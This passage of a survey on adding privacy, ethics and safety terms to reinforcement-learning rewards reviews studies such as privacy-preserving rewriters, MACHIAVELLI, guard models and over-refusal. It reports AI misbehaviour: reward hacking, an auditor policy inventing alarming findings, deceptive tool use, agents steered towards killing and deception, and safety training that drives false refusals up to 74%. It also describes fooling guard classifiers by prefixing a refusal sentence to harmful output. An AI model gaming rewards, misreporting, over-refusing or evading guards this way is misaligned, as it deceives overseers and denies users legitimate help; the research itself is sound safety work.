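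An empty rewrite leaks nothing, so the formula would give it 0 points, which is better than the −1 for a leak. A policy that still leaks often might do best by writing nothing. If its attempts leak with probability $q$ and otherwise earn 0.77, as the plain letter did, writing nothing has the higher average reward once $q$ exceeds about 44%. Huang and colleagues therefore give an empty rewrite −1 as well. A policy could easily avoid this penalty by writing a single harmless word, which would earn 0, but the reward for essential details favors writing more.

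The length penalty deals with the opposite trick. A policy can pad its rewrite with harmless material in the hope of matching more of the essential details. The factor $B$ is 1 up to a target length, which a stronger model's rewrite of the same query determines, and then falls:

$$B = \min\big(1,\ e^{\,1 - \text{length}/\text{target}}\big)$$

A rewrite of twice the target length keeps only 37% of its reward.

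The next table compares the trained rewriter with PAPILLON and PUFT, two earlier methods that prompt a model to rewrite queries. GPT-4o was the outside model, and Llama-3.1-8B combined GPT-4o's reply with the original query. Quality on general queries is the share of answers at least as good as GPT-4o's answer to the full query. Quality on medical queries is the share of exam questions answered correctly.

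| | Rewrites that leak, general | Quality, general | Rewrites that leak, medical | Quality, medical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local model only | | 87.2% | | 60.7% |
| PAPILLON | 3.0% | 92.2% | 46.7% | 49.2% |
| PUFT | 5.1% | 92.7% | 28.5% | 62.8% |
| *Need to Know* | 8.0% | 94.3% | 4.2% | 66.7% |
| GPT-4o, full query | | 100% | | 79.5% |

The trained rewriter leaked slightly more than the prompted ones on general queries and far less on medical ones, and it led to better answers on both. Retraining it without each part of the reward in turn confirmed that both parts matter. Without the leak penalty, 49.7% of general rewrites leaked. Without the reward for essential details, only 3.3% leaked, but medical rewrites kept 29.9% of what the outside model needed, compared with 71.0% under the full reward.

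The leak rates in the table use nearly the same test as the training reward. When Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini look for leaks more broadly, it flagged 68.4% of the trained policy's rewrites, compared with 70.4% for PUFT and 76.4% for PAPILLON. The most common problem was harmless-looking details that together could identify someone. Some of the flagged details may have been essential to the task, but a reward that checks details one at a time can't penalise what they reveal together. The rewriter also sometimes invented sensitive details, such as a pet Chihuahua that it added to a medical query.

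### Sorting answers with the reward

Cheng and colleagues trained a chain of three agents, in which the first drafts a message, the second checks it for privacy problems and the third writes the final version. They used DPO rather than a policy gradient, with training pairs that matched a preferred answer, whose reward was 0.5 or more, with a rejected answer, whose reward was lower.

Scores of −0.33 and −1 therefore both count as "rejected" for the agent that writes the final version, so it makes no difference to that agent's training that a helpful leak scores lower than a useless one. The difference can matter only for the checking agent, whose score is the average over several final versions written using its advice.

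The offset $b_2$ has a bigger effect, because it determines how helpful a clean answer must be to count as preferred. PrivacyLens grades helpfulness on four levels, converted to scores of 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1. If the training judge used the same levels, only the top level passes when $b_2$ is 0, the top two pass at 0.3, and the top three at 0.45. The results for Llama-3.1-8B fit this pattern. Leakage was 12.1%, 9.6% and 6.3% at these three settings, and helpfulness was 0.82, 0.78 and 0.74. Before training, leakage was 9.7% and helpfulness was 0.71, so training with the strictest helpfulness requirement increased leakage.

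The four models each wrote ten answers to each of 99 PrivacyLens cases that they hadn't seen in training. With $b_2 = 0.45$, they compared as follows.

| | Leaking answers, before | After | Cases with a leak in ten answers, before | After | Helpfulness before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.7% | 6.3% | 41.4% | 32.3% | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 12.0% | 10.5% | 63.6% | 60.6% | 0.40 | 0.43 |
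| Mistral-7B | 20.0% | 9.4% | 57.6% | 41.4% | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-4B | 13.9% | 11.7% | 34.3% | 31.3% | 0.86 | 0.86 |

Only Mistral-7B improved by a wide margin, and the judge was the original version of the same model. With GPT-4o as a second judge, measured leakage on Llama-3.1-8B also fell after training, from 13.5% to 9.9%. The two judges' scores agreed much less on helpfulness. The untrained Llama-3.2-1B averaged 0.40 with the Mistral judge and 0.03 with GPT-4o.

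These figures can't reliably rank *PrivAct* against CI-RL. Both studies used PrivacyLens, but with different setups and judges, and the untrained Llama-3.1-8B leaked in 9.7% of answers in *PrivAct* and 18.2% in the CI-RL study.

The columns for ten answers show that a modest leak rate adds up with repeated use. Larger models have the same problem. Schneier on Security's *LLMs and Contextual Integrity* (2026) quotes a study in which GPT-5's violations rose from 0.1% to 9.6% as the number of tasks grew from 1 to 40, and to 25.1% when each prompt ran five times. The model leaked different details on different runs. Instructions to protect privacy didn't solve the problem, because models tended to share either everything or nothing.

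### Matching the detail to the reader

Many organisations need to disclose information partially, with the amount of detail depending on who asks. If an employee asks how the last quarter went, an analyst might be allowed to see revenue trends, while an executive can also see profit targets and takeover plans. *Contextual Candour* (Srivastav, Pape and colleagues, October 2026) calls this graduated disclosure. Its policy reads the complete records and the user's role, which the surrounding system supplies, and has to write an answer with the right amount of detail.

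They trained three models with GRPO and a reward that has two main parts. For the disclosure reward, a language model judge estimates how much of the answer is of low, medium or high sensitivity, how many figures it contains and how deep it goes. The answer scores well if this profile suits the role, so an executive's answer can lose points for being too vague. For the leak penalty, a judge compares the answer with each fact that the role isn't allowed to know. A leaked fact costs

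$$w\,\big(qc + (1-q)m\big)$$

where $c$ is the judge's confidence and $m$ is the severity. An exact leak is the most severe, followed by a paraphrase and then an approximation, such as a rounded figure. The weights $w$ and $q$ are fixed. The worst few leaks in an answer count in full and the rest at a discount, which keeps the reward from reaching extreme values. Extra leaks therefore become cheaper, whereas in *Privacy-R1* they become more expensive.

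Srivastav and colleagues tested the models on invented company records with four roles, from intern to executive, and on clinical notes with three roles. The baseline was the same model with the disclosure policy in its prompt.

| | Leaking answers, prompt only | After training | Correct answers, prompt only | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Company records** | | | | |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 46.5% | 6.3% | 89.6% | 96.4% |
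| Llama-3.1-8B | 42.6% | 14.8% | 90.1% | 95.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 48.9% | 16.6% | 33.7% | 93.7% |
| **Clinical notes** | | | | |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 58.1% | 9.7% | 81.3% | 94.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45.2% | 38.4% | 76.5% | 85.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 52.6% | 27.2% | 75.9% | 92.5% |

These reductions are larger than in the other studies, except for Llama on clinical notes. The averages somewhat understate leakage to restricted users because they include users who may see everything, to whom nothing can leak. If the three clinical roles were equally common, Llama's 38.4% would mean that roughly 58% of answers to the two restricted roles leaked. The remaining leaks were often mild. For Qwen on clinical notes, 72% were approximations and 5% were exact.

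Both parts of the reward were necessary. On the company records, removing the leak penalty raised Qwen's leakage from 6.3% to 31.2%. Removing the disclosure reward raised it to 29.8%, even with the leak penalty still in place, and the policy gave everyone much the same short answer. Its answers averaged 51 words for interns and 62 for executives, compared with 98 and 376 under the full reward. A version that used less compute by replacing the judges with measures of text similarity still reduced leakage to 18.0%.

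The method requires a fixed access policy and a single ranking of roles, in which each role can see everything the roles below it can. A real company might not fit this ranking, since finance might see budgets but not personnel files, while human resources sees personnel files but not budgets. The model must also receive the user's correct role. Srivastav and colleagues leave it to other defences to stop a user from posing as an executive.

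Even a correctly identified recipient may want information for the wrong reason. A car dealer has good grounds to ask what a customer needs, but could use the fact that her old car has broken down to hold out for a higher price. *Loyal Agents* (2026) studies agents facing an opponent who actively probes for information to use against the user. It points out that norms about which details suit a setting don't cover this threat. An answer could follow every such norm and still weaken the user's position.

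## Rewards for ethical conduct

A program can find a slur or a leaked name by checking the words of an answer, but it often can't detect wrongdoing that way. "I take the coat" describes a theft if the coat is someone else's, but not if it belongs to the speaker. People who agree on all the facts may also disagree about whether an act is wrong. *MoralReason* (An and Du, 2025) uses the case of a soldier who finds a wounded enemy who can't fight now but will soon be able to. Killing the enemy might save lives, but he is helpless.

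To include an ethics term in the reward, a developer has to score a model's conduct as a number. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that test the ethics of language models. Most of the tests check whether a model agrees with people about carefully chosen scenarios, so they may miss the moral reasoning that real use requires. A reward based on this kind of agreement would have the same weakness.

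### A conscience for text adventures

Early work used text adventures, where an agent's choices have consequences. Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021), in *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, used 25 games from the 1980s in which the player types commands and earns points for progress. Students spent six months reading over 400,000 lines of source code and marking every action that helps or harms someone. They counted an act as immoral if it had bad aspects, even if other considerations might outweigh them, and rated its degree from 1 to 3, with attempted theft at 1, theft at 2 and murder at 3.

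An agent's immorality score is the sum of these degrees over an episode. The degrees were meant only to rank acts, but adding them treats them as amounts, so two thefts score worse than one murder.

The games often reward bad behaviour. When human experts played through them, 17.2% of the actions that earned points were immoral. In one game, the player gains points by gruesomely killing a lizard.

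The agent in these experiments used GPT-2 to propose commands and a second network to estimate the total future points from each one. This estimate is the command's Q-value, written $Q(c,a)$ for command $a$ in situation $c$, and the agent learns to prefer commands with high values. Hendrycks and colleagues added a conscience, a small language model trained on people's judgements of everyday scenarios. It reads a sentence such as "I kill the lizard." and returns an immorality score $f(a)$. If the score passes a threshold $\tau$, the program subtracts 10 from the Q-value:

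$$Q'(c,a) = Q(c,a) - 10 \cdot \mathbb{1}[f(a) > \tau]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. If killing the lizard has a Q-value of 6 and walking away has 4, the corrected values are −4 and 4, so the agent walks away.

This method corrects the agent's choices and leaves the reward alone. Hendrycks and colleagues also tried subtracting 0.5 from the reward for each immoral action, which is closer to the safety terms used with policy gradients. The table compares the two methods, first with the conscience and then with the students' own labels in its place:

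| | Immorality | Share of game completed |
|---|---|---|
| Random commands | 2.75 | 0.9% |
| Agent trained for points | 3.13 | 3.7% |
| Penalty in the reward, conscience | 2.15 | 3.7% |
| Corrected choices, conscience | 1.90 | 3.6% |
| Penalty in the reward, true labels | 1.26 | 3.6% |
| Corrected choices, true labels | 0.13 | 3.5% |

Correcting the agent's choices with the conscience cut immorality by 39% with almost no loss of progress, and immorality fell in 22 of the 25 games. Immorality nearly disappeared when the true labels were used in place of the conscience's predictions, so most of the remaining harm came from the conscience's mistakes. The conscience was right only 63.4% of the time on a hard test of moral judgement.

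Putting the penalty in the reward worked less well than subtracting it from the Q-value, even with perfect labels, probably in part because the penalty was too small. If killing the lizard earned 5 points, the agent would still gain 4.5 after the penalty, whereas subtracting 10 from the Q-value effectively bans the action. With a penalty in the reward, a scorer can wait to see what an action leads to before judging it, but this experiment didn't use that advantage.

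The kind of moral knowledge also affected the results. A conscience trained to estimate how pleasant a situation is for people allowed more immoral acts overall, with a score of 2.44, but it reduced the score for acts of degree 3 from 0.054 to 0.040. All these agents completed less than 4% of the games on average, so the results provide little evidence about longer plans.

### Points against harm in MACHIAVELLI

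In 2023, Pan, Chan and colleagues published MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of 134 text games in which the player picks from a list of actions. Its labels cover more than 572,000 scenarios and support three measures. Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, define them as follows for a playthrough with scenarios $c_1, \ldots, c_n$:

$$\text{violations} = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[\text{a rule is broken in } c_t], \qquad \text{disutility} = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[u(c_t) < 0]$$

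$$\text{power} = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \big(I_{\text{energy}} + I_{\text{money}} + I_{\text{well-being}} + I_{\text{influence}}\big)(c_t)$$

The rules forbid acts such as deception, stealing and killing. The function $u$ measures the effect on other characters' well-being, and each $I$ measures one kind of power over the world. Researchers average each measure over several playthroughs. Disutility counts the times someone is worse off, without weighting them by how much. Violations aren't weighted by severity either, so a scenario with a lie counts as much as one with a killing.

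Mujtaba and colleagues reran the main comparison on ten of the games. One agent learned to maximise points. Another also had a conscience, which lowered the Q-values of actions that a classifier considered immoral, harmful or power-seeking. In this table, points are a percentage of the maximum, and the other scores are relative to an agent that acts at random:

| | Points | Violations | Power | Disutility |
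|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random agent | 12.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained for points | 29.7 | 162 | 164 | 177 |
| Trained with a conscience | 27.7 | 106 | 106 | 106 |
| Llama 2 7B, prompted | 12.8 | 104 | 101 | 98 |
| Llama 2 7B, told to act ethically | 12.4 | 97 | 99 | 101 |

Training for points alone raised violations by 62% over random play. The conscience removed about nine tenths of that increase but reduced points by 7%. Llama 2 caused little harm, but it also scored barely better than chance, and it is a weak model by current standards.

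The researchers' own method leaves the points-trained agent unchanged and combines its choices with a classifier's when the agent acts. With the two weighted equally, violations averaged 100, slightly fewer than for the agent trained with a conscience, but points fell to 15.6. On these totals, training with a conscience gave the better trade-off between points and violations.

A total can also hide cases where one kind of wrong falls while another rises. When Mujtaba and colleagues steered agents on one kind of conduct at a time, killing and physical harm tended to fall as deception and spying rose, and vice versa. In the games, lying is often the alternative to killing. Penalising only killing may therefore lead to more lying, which most people would accept, but penalising only lying may lead to more killing.

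### Duty and welfare as formulas

If the situation is simple enough, a developer can write the moral rule as a formula instead of using a classifier. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) did this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 points and the other player gets none.

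They tested two moral theories. Deontology judges an act by whether it respects a duty, and here the duty is never to betray someone who has just cooperated:

$$R_{\text{duty}} = \begin{cases} -3 & \text{if the model defects and the opponent cooperated last round} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Utilitarianism judges an act by its effect on everyone's welfare, so its reward is the total payoff:

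$$R_{\text{welfare}} = \text{model's points} + \text{opponent's points}$$

A third reward was the model's own points, and a fourth added the duty penalty to those points. The table works out one move against an opponent who repeats the previous round's choice:

| Opponent | Model | Own points | Duty | Welfare | Own points and duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperated, cooperates again | Cooperates | 3 | **0** | **6** | **3** |
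| | Defects | **4** | −3 | 4 | 1 |
| Defected, defects again | Cooperates | 0 | 0 | **4** | 0 |
| | Defects | **1** | 0 | 2 | **1** |

Against a cooperator, all three moral rewards favour cooperation. Against a defector, the duty reward is zero either way, so it doesn't change how the model treats defectors. Adding the model's own points to the duty reward favours defection. The welfare reward still favours cooperation, because the opponent's 4 points make a larger total than 1 point each, so a model trained on welfare alone is easy to exploit. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) notes similar earlier findings that ethical constraints encouraged cooperation but left models more open to exploitation by selfish players.

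The duty and welfare rewards can also conflict. If betraying a cooperator earned 7 points instead of 4, the total would be 7 for betrayal and 6 for cooperation. The welfare reward would then favour betrayal, while the duty reward would still penalise it.

Tennant and colleagues used PPO to train Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They labelled the moves "action1" and "action2" to discourage the model from repeating text about the dilemma from its training data. In the prompt, they listed the payoffs and the last round's moves. They also told the model to choose the move that would bring the highest score, but the models learned the conduct that earned moral rewards. A model that had first learned to play selfishly could also unlearn this behaviour.

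Some of this conduct carried over to four other two-player games. But the welfare-trained model cooperated even where defecting gave the higher total payoff, so it had apparently learned to cooperate rather than to maximise welfare. Swapping the action labels also broke the learned conduct, which suggests that part of what was learned depended on the labels. An and Du add that the training and test games are so alike that success on the test games is weak evidence of a general principle.

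The formulas are easy to inspect, but they require a table of payoffs, and a request for advice about an ageing parent doesn't include one.

### Rewarding good traits in conversation

OpenAI tried a broader approach in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, June 2026), which describes 15 traits the researchers wanted a model to have. Truthfulness, for example, means making claims as strong as the evidence supports, but no stronger. Corrigibility means accepting correction or shutdown. "Universalizable fairness" means applying standards that would still look fair if the people involved swapped places.

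A language model wrote realistic conversations for each trait in 12 subject areas. For example, the trait of planning for things to go wrong led to one conversation about coming off a medication and another about a risky firmware update. The conversations were meant to involve conflicting interests or uncertain facts, so that neither a bare refusal nor simple obedience would be a good answer. Each had its own criteria for a good answer and a list of failures to avoid, and the reward reinforced answers that met the criteria and avoided the failures.

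The researchers replaced 5% of an ordinary reinforcement learning mix with these conversations and compared the result with a model trained on the ordinary mix for the same amount of compute. On new conversations testing seven of the traits, the score rose from 0.406 to 0.607. They also compared the models on 53 evaluations built independently of the training data, on subjects such as deception, reward hacking and health. The trait-trained model did better on 44 of them, including MACHIAVELLI, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After correction for the number of tests, 30 gains and 3 losses were statistically significant.

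A further run tested how far the effect could spread. Here the 5% came only from health conversations, and the researchers tested the model on other subjects. It beat the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations, with 14 significant gains and one significant loss. In these examples, a higher score is better:

| | Baseline | Health-only training |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding reward hacking on impossible coding tasks | 0.136 | 0.400 |
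| Avoiding deception in the written reasoning | 0.595 | 0.663 |
| Questions about alignment | 0.940 | 0.983 |
| General misalignment | 0.840 | 0.877 |

The last difference could easily be chance, but the others are significant. After learning better conduct with patients, the model also cheated less at programming, so what it learned extends beyond medicine. In the reverse test, Jagadeesh and colleagues removed all health and science conversations from the full set, and the model still improved on health evaluations.

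Another model, trained on the same conversations but with a reward for general helpfulness and following instructions, showed no significant improvement on any of ten representative evaluations. Training with the trait rewards improved results on seven. This comparison is the study's best evidence that the ethics term, rather than the conversations, caused the improvements.

Refusals complicate the result, because the trait-trained model refused 23.9% of the time on the alignment evaluations, compared with 13.2% for the baseline. In everyday chats the rate rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. Jagadeesh and colleagues therefore compared only prompts that both models answered, and found gains on 19 of 20 evaluations, averaging 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. But seven of those 20 measure the trained traits directly. On the other 13 the average gain was about 0.06, and on the tests of scheming and deceptive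 reasoning it was practically zero. Refusing may well be the right response on some of those tests, but the reward seems to have improved the answers themselves by less than the headline figure.

The model might also have learned to recognise tests and behave well in them, or to write what a grader likes. As a partial check, 16 of the 53 evaluations used prompts from real ChatGPT traffic. The trait-trained model scored higher on 14 of these, by an average of 3.6 points. The average gain on the other 37 works out at about 11.5 points, so the benefit for ordinary users is probably smaller than the overall average of 9.1 points. Much misconduct also remained, and on one test of deceptive tool use the rate fell only from 91.3% to 67.8%.

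The new conduct was fairly hard to undo. When a prompt told the models to play a bad doctor, the baseline's average score on health tests fell by 0.25 and the trait-trained model's by 0.12. Instructions to play a careful doctor helped both about equally. The trait-trained model also held up better when the researchers trained it to give bad medical advice. For that test, though, they compared it with a model that had not had reinforcement learning, so the difference could come from the trait rewards or from reinforcement learning in general.

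Jagadeesh and colleagues call their work a promising direction, not a complete solution, and want to see it repeated with other model families, stronger attacks and longer harmful training. They acknowledge that results on tests that look different may have a common cause, such as a tendency towards honesty, and consider this part of their hypothesis. Their data gives it modest support. Across 13 OpenAI models, scores on 33 alignment evaluations had an average correlation of 0.11, which is more than chance would produce but far too low for one number to represent a model's ethics.

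### Whose standard to score

Each of these rewards reflects someone's view of right and wrong, such as that of the students who marked up the text adventures or the researchers who chose 15 traits. Developers disagree about where the ethical standard should come from.

One option is to base the reward on a single written standard. The best argument for this, made by Tennant and colleagues, is that people can read the standard. When a reward model learns from human comparisons, the values stay implicit, and people may not discover which values the policy has learned until it is in use. People can criticize and correct a written rule before training starts. The OpenAI study shows that training on written traits can work. Jagadeesh and colleagues also cite a 2023 experiment by Kundu and colleagues at Anthropic, in which the short principle "do what's best for humanity" partly replaced a longer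 list of specific faults.

The objection is that whoever writes the standard sets it for other people too. Mujtaba and colleagues argue that values differ too much between cultures and applications for one predefined set of norms to suit them all. One of OpenAI's traits, "anti-hierarchy governance", favours open criteria and distributed voice over processes based on prestige or dominance. Many armies, churches and family firms would reject that as a general rule. Training raised the score for this trait from 0.515 to 0.752. Jagadeesh and colleagues don't claim that their list is definitive, and they say the choice of values should draw on public deliberation and democratic input.

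A second option is to have many people judge conduct and to train on their combined judgements. No single author then decides what is ethical, and raters can respond to features of a case that no rule-writer anticipated. This works well where people agree. The conscience model in *Jiminy Cricket* learned from common moral judgements of this sort, and it substantially reduced the agent's immoral acts despite its low accuracy.

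Where people disagree, the result depends on who the raters are, and Tennant and colleagues point out that they are often an unrepresentative sample. Training can also exaggerate a small majority, because a low KL weight $\beta$ magnifies small gaps in reward. Suppose 60% of raters think the soldier should spare the wounded man and 40% think he should kill him. If a reward model matches these choices and the starting model is evenly split, the optimal policy gives the majority's answer 60% of the time when $\beta$ is 1, but 98% of the time when $\beta$ is 0.1.

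The remaining option is to keep several standards separate and choose between them later. Supporters can argue that this avoids both imposing one group's ethics and blending incompatible views into one that nobody holds. In *Contextual Moral Value Alignment Through Context-Based Aggregation* (2024), five copies of a chat model each learned from a classifier for a different moral value. Another model then combined their answers to suit a given moral profile. The share of answers that fitted respect for authority rose from 91.6% to 98.8%, but training had maximised this same score.

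An and Du tested separate standards on 680 harder dilemmas, each with two possible actions, on which human annotators had disagreed. Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned through each dilemma as a utilitarian, as a deontologist and as a follower of virtue ethics, which asks what a person of good character would do, and its choices became the labels. For the wounded enemy, the utilitarian label was to kill him and the other two were to refuse.

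They then trained a separate copy of Qwen3-4B for each theory, using GRPO. An answer earned 3 points for choosing the action that the theory favoured, −1 for the other action and −3 if its choice was unclear. It also earned 0.3 points for each of the theory's typical words in its reasoning, up to a maximum of 2. An answer that chose the wrong action but earned the full vocabulary bonus scored 1, less than the 3 for choosing the right action without any bonus. But GRPO compared answers only in groups of four, so if all four chose the wrong action, vocabulary alone determined which of them training made more likely.

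The test used 50 new dilemmas and a prompt that didn't mention any theory. An and Du measured how often each model's choices fitted each theory, then rescaled the three results so that they added up to 1:

| | Utilitarian | Deontological | Virtue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.207 | 0.207 | 0.586 |
| Trained on utilitarian labels | **0.964** | 0.014 | 0.022 |
| Trained on deontological labels | 0.265 | **0.657** | 0.079 |

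Training on virtue ethics brought no improvement over the starting model. The other two runs show that the same method can push a model towards rival standards with only 119 training dilemmas. However, the figures overstate the method's effect, because An and Du report the highest score each run reached on the test dilemmas, and the deontological model got worse after the halfway point. The softmax used to rescale the scores also enlarges small differences. At a temperature of 0.1, raw scores of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6 would become about 0.21, 0.21 and 0.58, which is almost exactly the pattern before training.

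Someone still has to choose among separate standards. Mujtaba and colleagues, who want operators to be able to adjust each value, showed that the adjustment works in both directions. They steered the agents trained with a conscience towards wrongdoing, and deception, killing and intended harm rose almost to the level of the agents trained only for points. The researchers see this as useful when the original values turn out to be mistaken, but an operator with bad intentions could do the same. The adjustment also changes only the weight of each value, and the definitions of deception and harm still come from MACHIAVELLI's single set of labels.

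The dispute may affect fewer decisions than it seems to. The three theories supported the same action in about three quarters of An and Du's 680 dilemmas (all but 171), even though the dilemmas were chosen because people disagreed about them. In one, a police officer faces an armed abuser who is about to kill his victim and ignores orders to drop the weapon, and the label under all three theories was to shoot. One language model produced all the labels, so some of the agreement may reflect that model's biases. If the figure is roughly right, a developer could train on a shared standard for most cases and would need separate standards only for the rest.

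## Changes in style, meaning and general ability

Developers add a safety term to make answers less harmful, but a policy-gradient update raises or lowers the probability of a whole answer, including its length, tone and opening words. If safe answers tend to contain warnings, training for safety will produce more warnings, even though nobody added a reward for them.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, give a formula for this side effect. Let $s$ measure some trait of an answer, for instance 1 if it contains a warning and 0 if it doesn't. Let $\omega$ be the answer's probability after an update divided by its probability before. The average level $T$ of the trait then changes by

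$$\Delta T = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s)$$

George Price published this equation in 1970 to describe how natural selection changes a population. In training, a trait spreads if the answers that have it gain probability on average, whether or not the trait helped earn the reward.

Suppose half of a policy's answers contain a warning. Of the answers with a warning, 80% are safe, compared with 40% of those without. If an update multiplies the probability of every safe answer by 1.2, it must multiply the probability of every unsafe answer by 0.7, and the share of answers with a warning rises from 50% to 55%. Removing all the unsafe answers would raise it to 67%. With a neural network, the share can rise further, because making one answer with a warning more likely also affects similar answers.

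Soubki and colleagues tested the formula on a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters, which they trained on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included another person's suggested answer, but the model was rewarded only for correct answers. They then gave the model 512 questions with wrong suggestions. When the suggestions in training had been right half the time, one run in three ended with the model following almost every wrong suggestion. When they had been right 75% or 90% of the time, two runs in three ended this way. Suggestions that were right 25% of the time or less, no better than guessing among the four options, had almost no such effect.

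The formula matched the measured change to within 0.016. Because the formula is true by definition, the match mainly shows that the samples were large enough. Soubki and colleagues acknowledge that it can explain a change afterwards but can't predict one. They suggest subtracting a penalty for any unwanted trait that spreads, but a developer has to think of the trait before measuring it.

### When a refusal hides harm

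A trait does more damage if the scorer counts it as safety, because the policy can then earn the reward without being safe. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) found that guard models make this error with refusals, and traced it to the training data. In WildGuardMix, a widely used dataset, half of the 21,286 responses to harmful prompts are refusals, and every refusal is labelled "unharmful". In another dataset, GR-Train, only 114 of 19,750 refusals are labelled "harmful".

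Dataset builders often get the harmless responses from a safety-trained model, which refuses, and the harmful ones from a model without such training. A guard can therefore label most of its training examples correctly by looking for an apology. A guard that does this can mislabel a response that apologises and then explains how to build a bomb.

To test for this, the researchers inserted a refusal sentence at the start of harmful responses and left the rest unchanged. As a control, they inserted other sentences, such as one about the capital of France. The table shows the share of 282 harmful responses that a guard flagged at first but labelled harmless after at least one of three insertions:

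| Guard model | Training data | Refusal sentence | Control sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard-7B | WildGuardMix | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner-1B | GR-Train | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner-8B | GR-Train | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | Aegis2 | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | derived from Aegis2 | 4.9% | 3.6% |

WildGuard had flagged only 67.4% of the harmful responses before the refusal sentences were added, so the sentences made it miss more than half of those it had caught. The effect grew as the refusal became more complete. "I cannot" changed the label of 4.6% of the responses, "I cannot fulfill your request" changed 21.4%, and adding an apology raised this to 37.7%. The wording hardly affected the two guards trained with Aegis2 data. That dataset includes 5,200 synthetic safe responses that explain a danger or offer an alternative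 as well as plain refusals, which probably helped, although the guards differ in other ways too.

Feng and colleagues didn't train a policy against these guards, but their figures for Qwen3Guard show how such training could go wrong. The Qwen team's hybrid reward penalises unsafe answers and refusals, and otherwise gives the full helpfulness score. A single refusal sentence hid the harm from the 8-billion-parameter guard in 3.1% of harmful responses on average. The guard also relabelled only 18.6% of those responses as refusals. The rest, about 2.5% of harmful responses, would escape both penalties, so training would make them more common.

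The researchers reduced the problem by suppressing a small set of the guards' internal components, without retraining. Across seven guards, the average share of hidden harmful responses fell from 16.4% to 3.4%, and the guards still recognised genuine refusals about as well as before.

In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a small Claude model to question other models and uncover hidden misbehaviour. When they scored each investigation separately, the policy learned to exploit the scorer by making up alarming findings or announcing conclusions it hadn't established. Having a judge compare two investigations of the same model worked better. They also had to include models with no hidden misbehaviour to keep the auditor from raising too many false alarms.

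### Words and templates in place of intent

Even with correct labels, a policy can learn the wrong lesson from its prompts. If every training prompt is harmful, refusing whenever the word "exploit" appears earns full marks. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *DeShortcut-Align*, looked for such shortcuts in models that reason before answering. They followed a GRPO run and describe three phases:

- For about 40 steps, the reward rose quickly and the policy's safety came to depend on the chat template, the markers placed around a user's message.
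- From there to step 100, that dependence shrank, but over-refusal kept rising. The researchers take this as a shift towards reacting to sensitive words.
- After step 100, the reward was close to its maximum and the training signal faded.

In the last phase, nearly every answer in a group earned the same reward, so training could no longer correct the shortcuts the model had learned.

Liu and colleagues dealt with sensitive words by adding harmless prompts. They hid each word of a harmful prompt in turn and measured how much the probability of the refusal changed. Then they had GPT-4o write a harmless question that used the most influential words, and rewarded the policy for helping. To reduce the dependence on the template, they made the template's tokens invisible to the model's attention mechanism and trained the policy to give the same safe answer without them. These are the results for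 a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model with 7 billion parameters:

| | Safe answers to harmful prompts | Average drop without template | False refusals | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.4% | 1.2 points | 1.7% | 67.7 |
| GRPO | 99.9% | 6.5 | 74.3% | 63.9 |
| with harmless prompts | 98.4% | 12.9 | 28.7% | 65.1 |
| with hidden template | 99.3% | 2.6 | 70.0% | 63.0 |
| with both | 97.1% | 3.6 | 31.0% | 65.8 |

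The harmless prompts removed most of the false refusals, but on their own they doubled the dependence on the template, presumably because the policy used one shortcut more when the other no longer increased the reward. The combination kept both problems fairly small but lowered safety by almost three points.

In a version of the experiment with supervised learning, harmless prompts built around randomly chosen words lowered false refusals from 48.7% to 35.3%, and those built around the most influential words lowered them to 28.0%. Random words therefore produced about two thirds of the improvement. Choosing words by their influence made more difference to safety, which fell by 10 points with random words and by 4 with influential ones.

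### Length, warnings and sameness

Some changes of style are easy to notice, such as the stock advice to seek therapy from Bai and colleagues' early policies.

Zhou, Ji and colleagues, in *Sequence to Sequence Reward Modeling*, measured two such changes in models with 2 and 7 billion parameters. In the first experiment, the models summarised dialogues, and the reward model learned from GPT-4's preferences. The criteria included conciseness, but GPT-4 preferred the longer summary in 61% of pairs. After PPO, the smaller model's summaries were 10% longer and the larger model's were 12% longer.

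The second experiment used human safety preferences, and both models collapsed into stock refusals. The proposed remedy is a reward model that writes a corrected version of an answer instead of giving it a number. Suppose the policy writes "No, that is a myth, you idiot" and the correction is "No, that is a myth." Each word before the texts diverge earns a point. Each later word loses a point if it differs from what the reward model would have written next, and scores zero if it matches.

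In the table, "written, summed" means the researchers added up the points and gave the policy only the total. A separate reward model scored helpfulness, and the spread is the standard deviation of its scores. MT-Bench rates general conversation out of 10. The last column compares each model's safety with the starting model's, as judged by GPT-4.

| | Helpfulness | Spread | MT-Bench | Safety win rate |
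|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2 billion parameters** | | | | |
| Before PPO | −3.45 | 3.20 | 5.59 | 50% |
| Single number | −9.57 | 0.79 | 5.09 | 59% |
| Written, summed | −9.16 | 2.83 | 5.45 | 71% |
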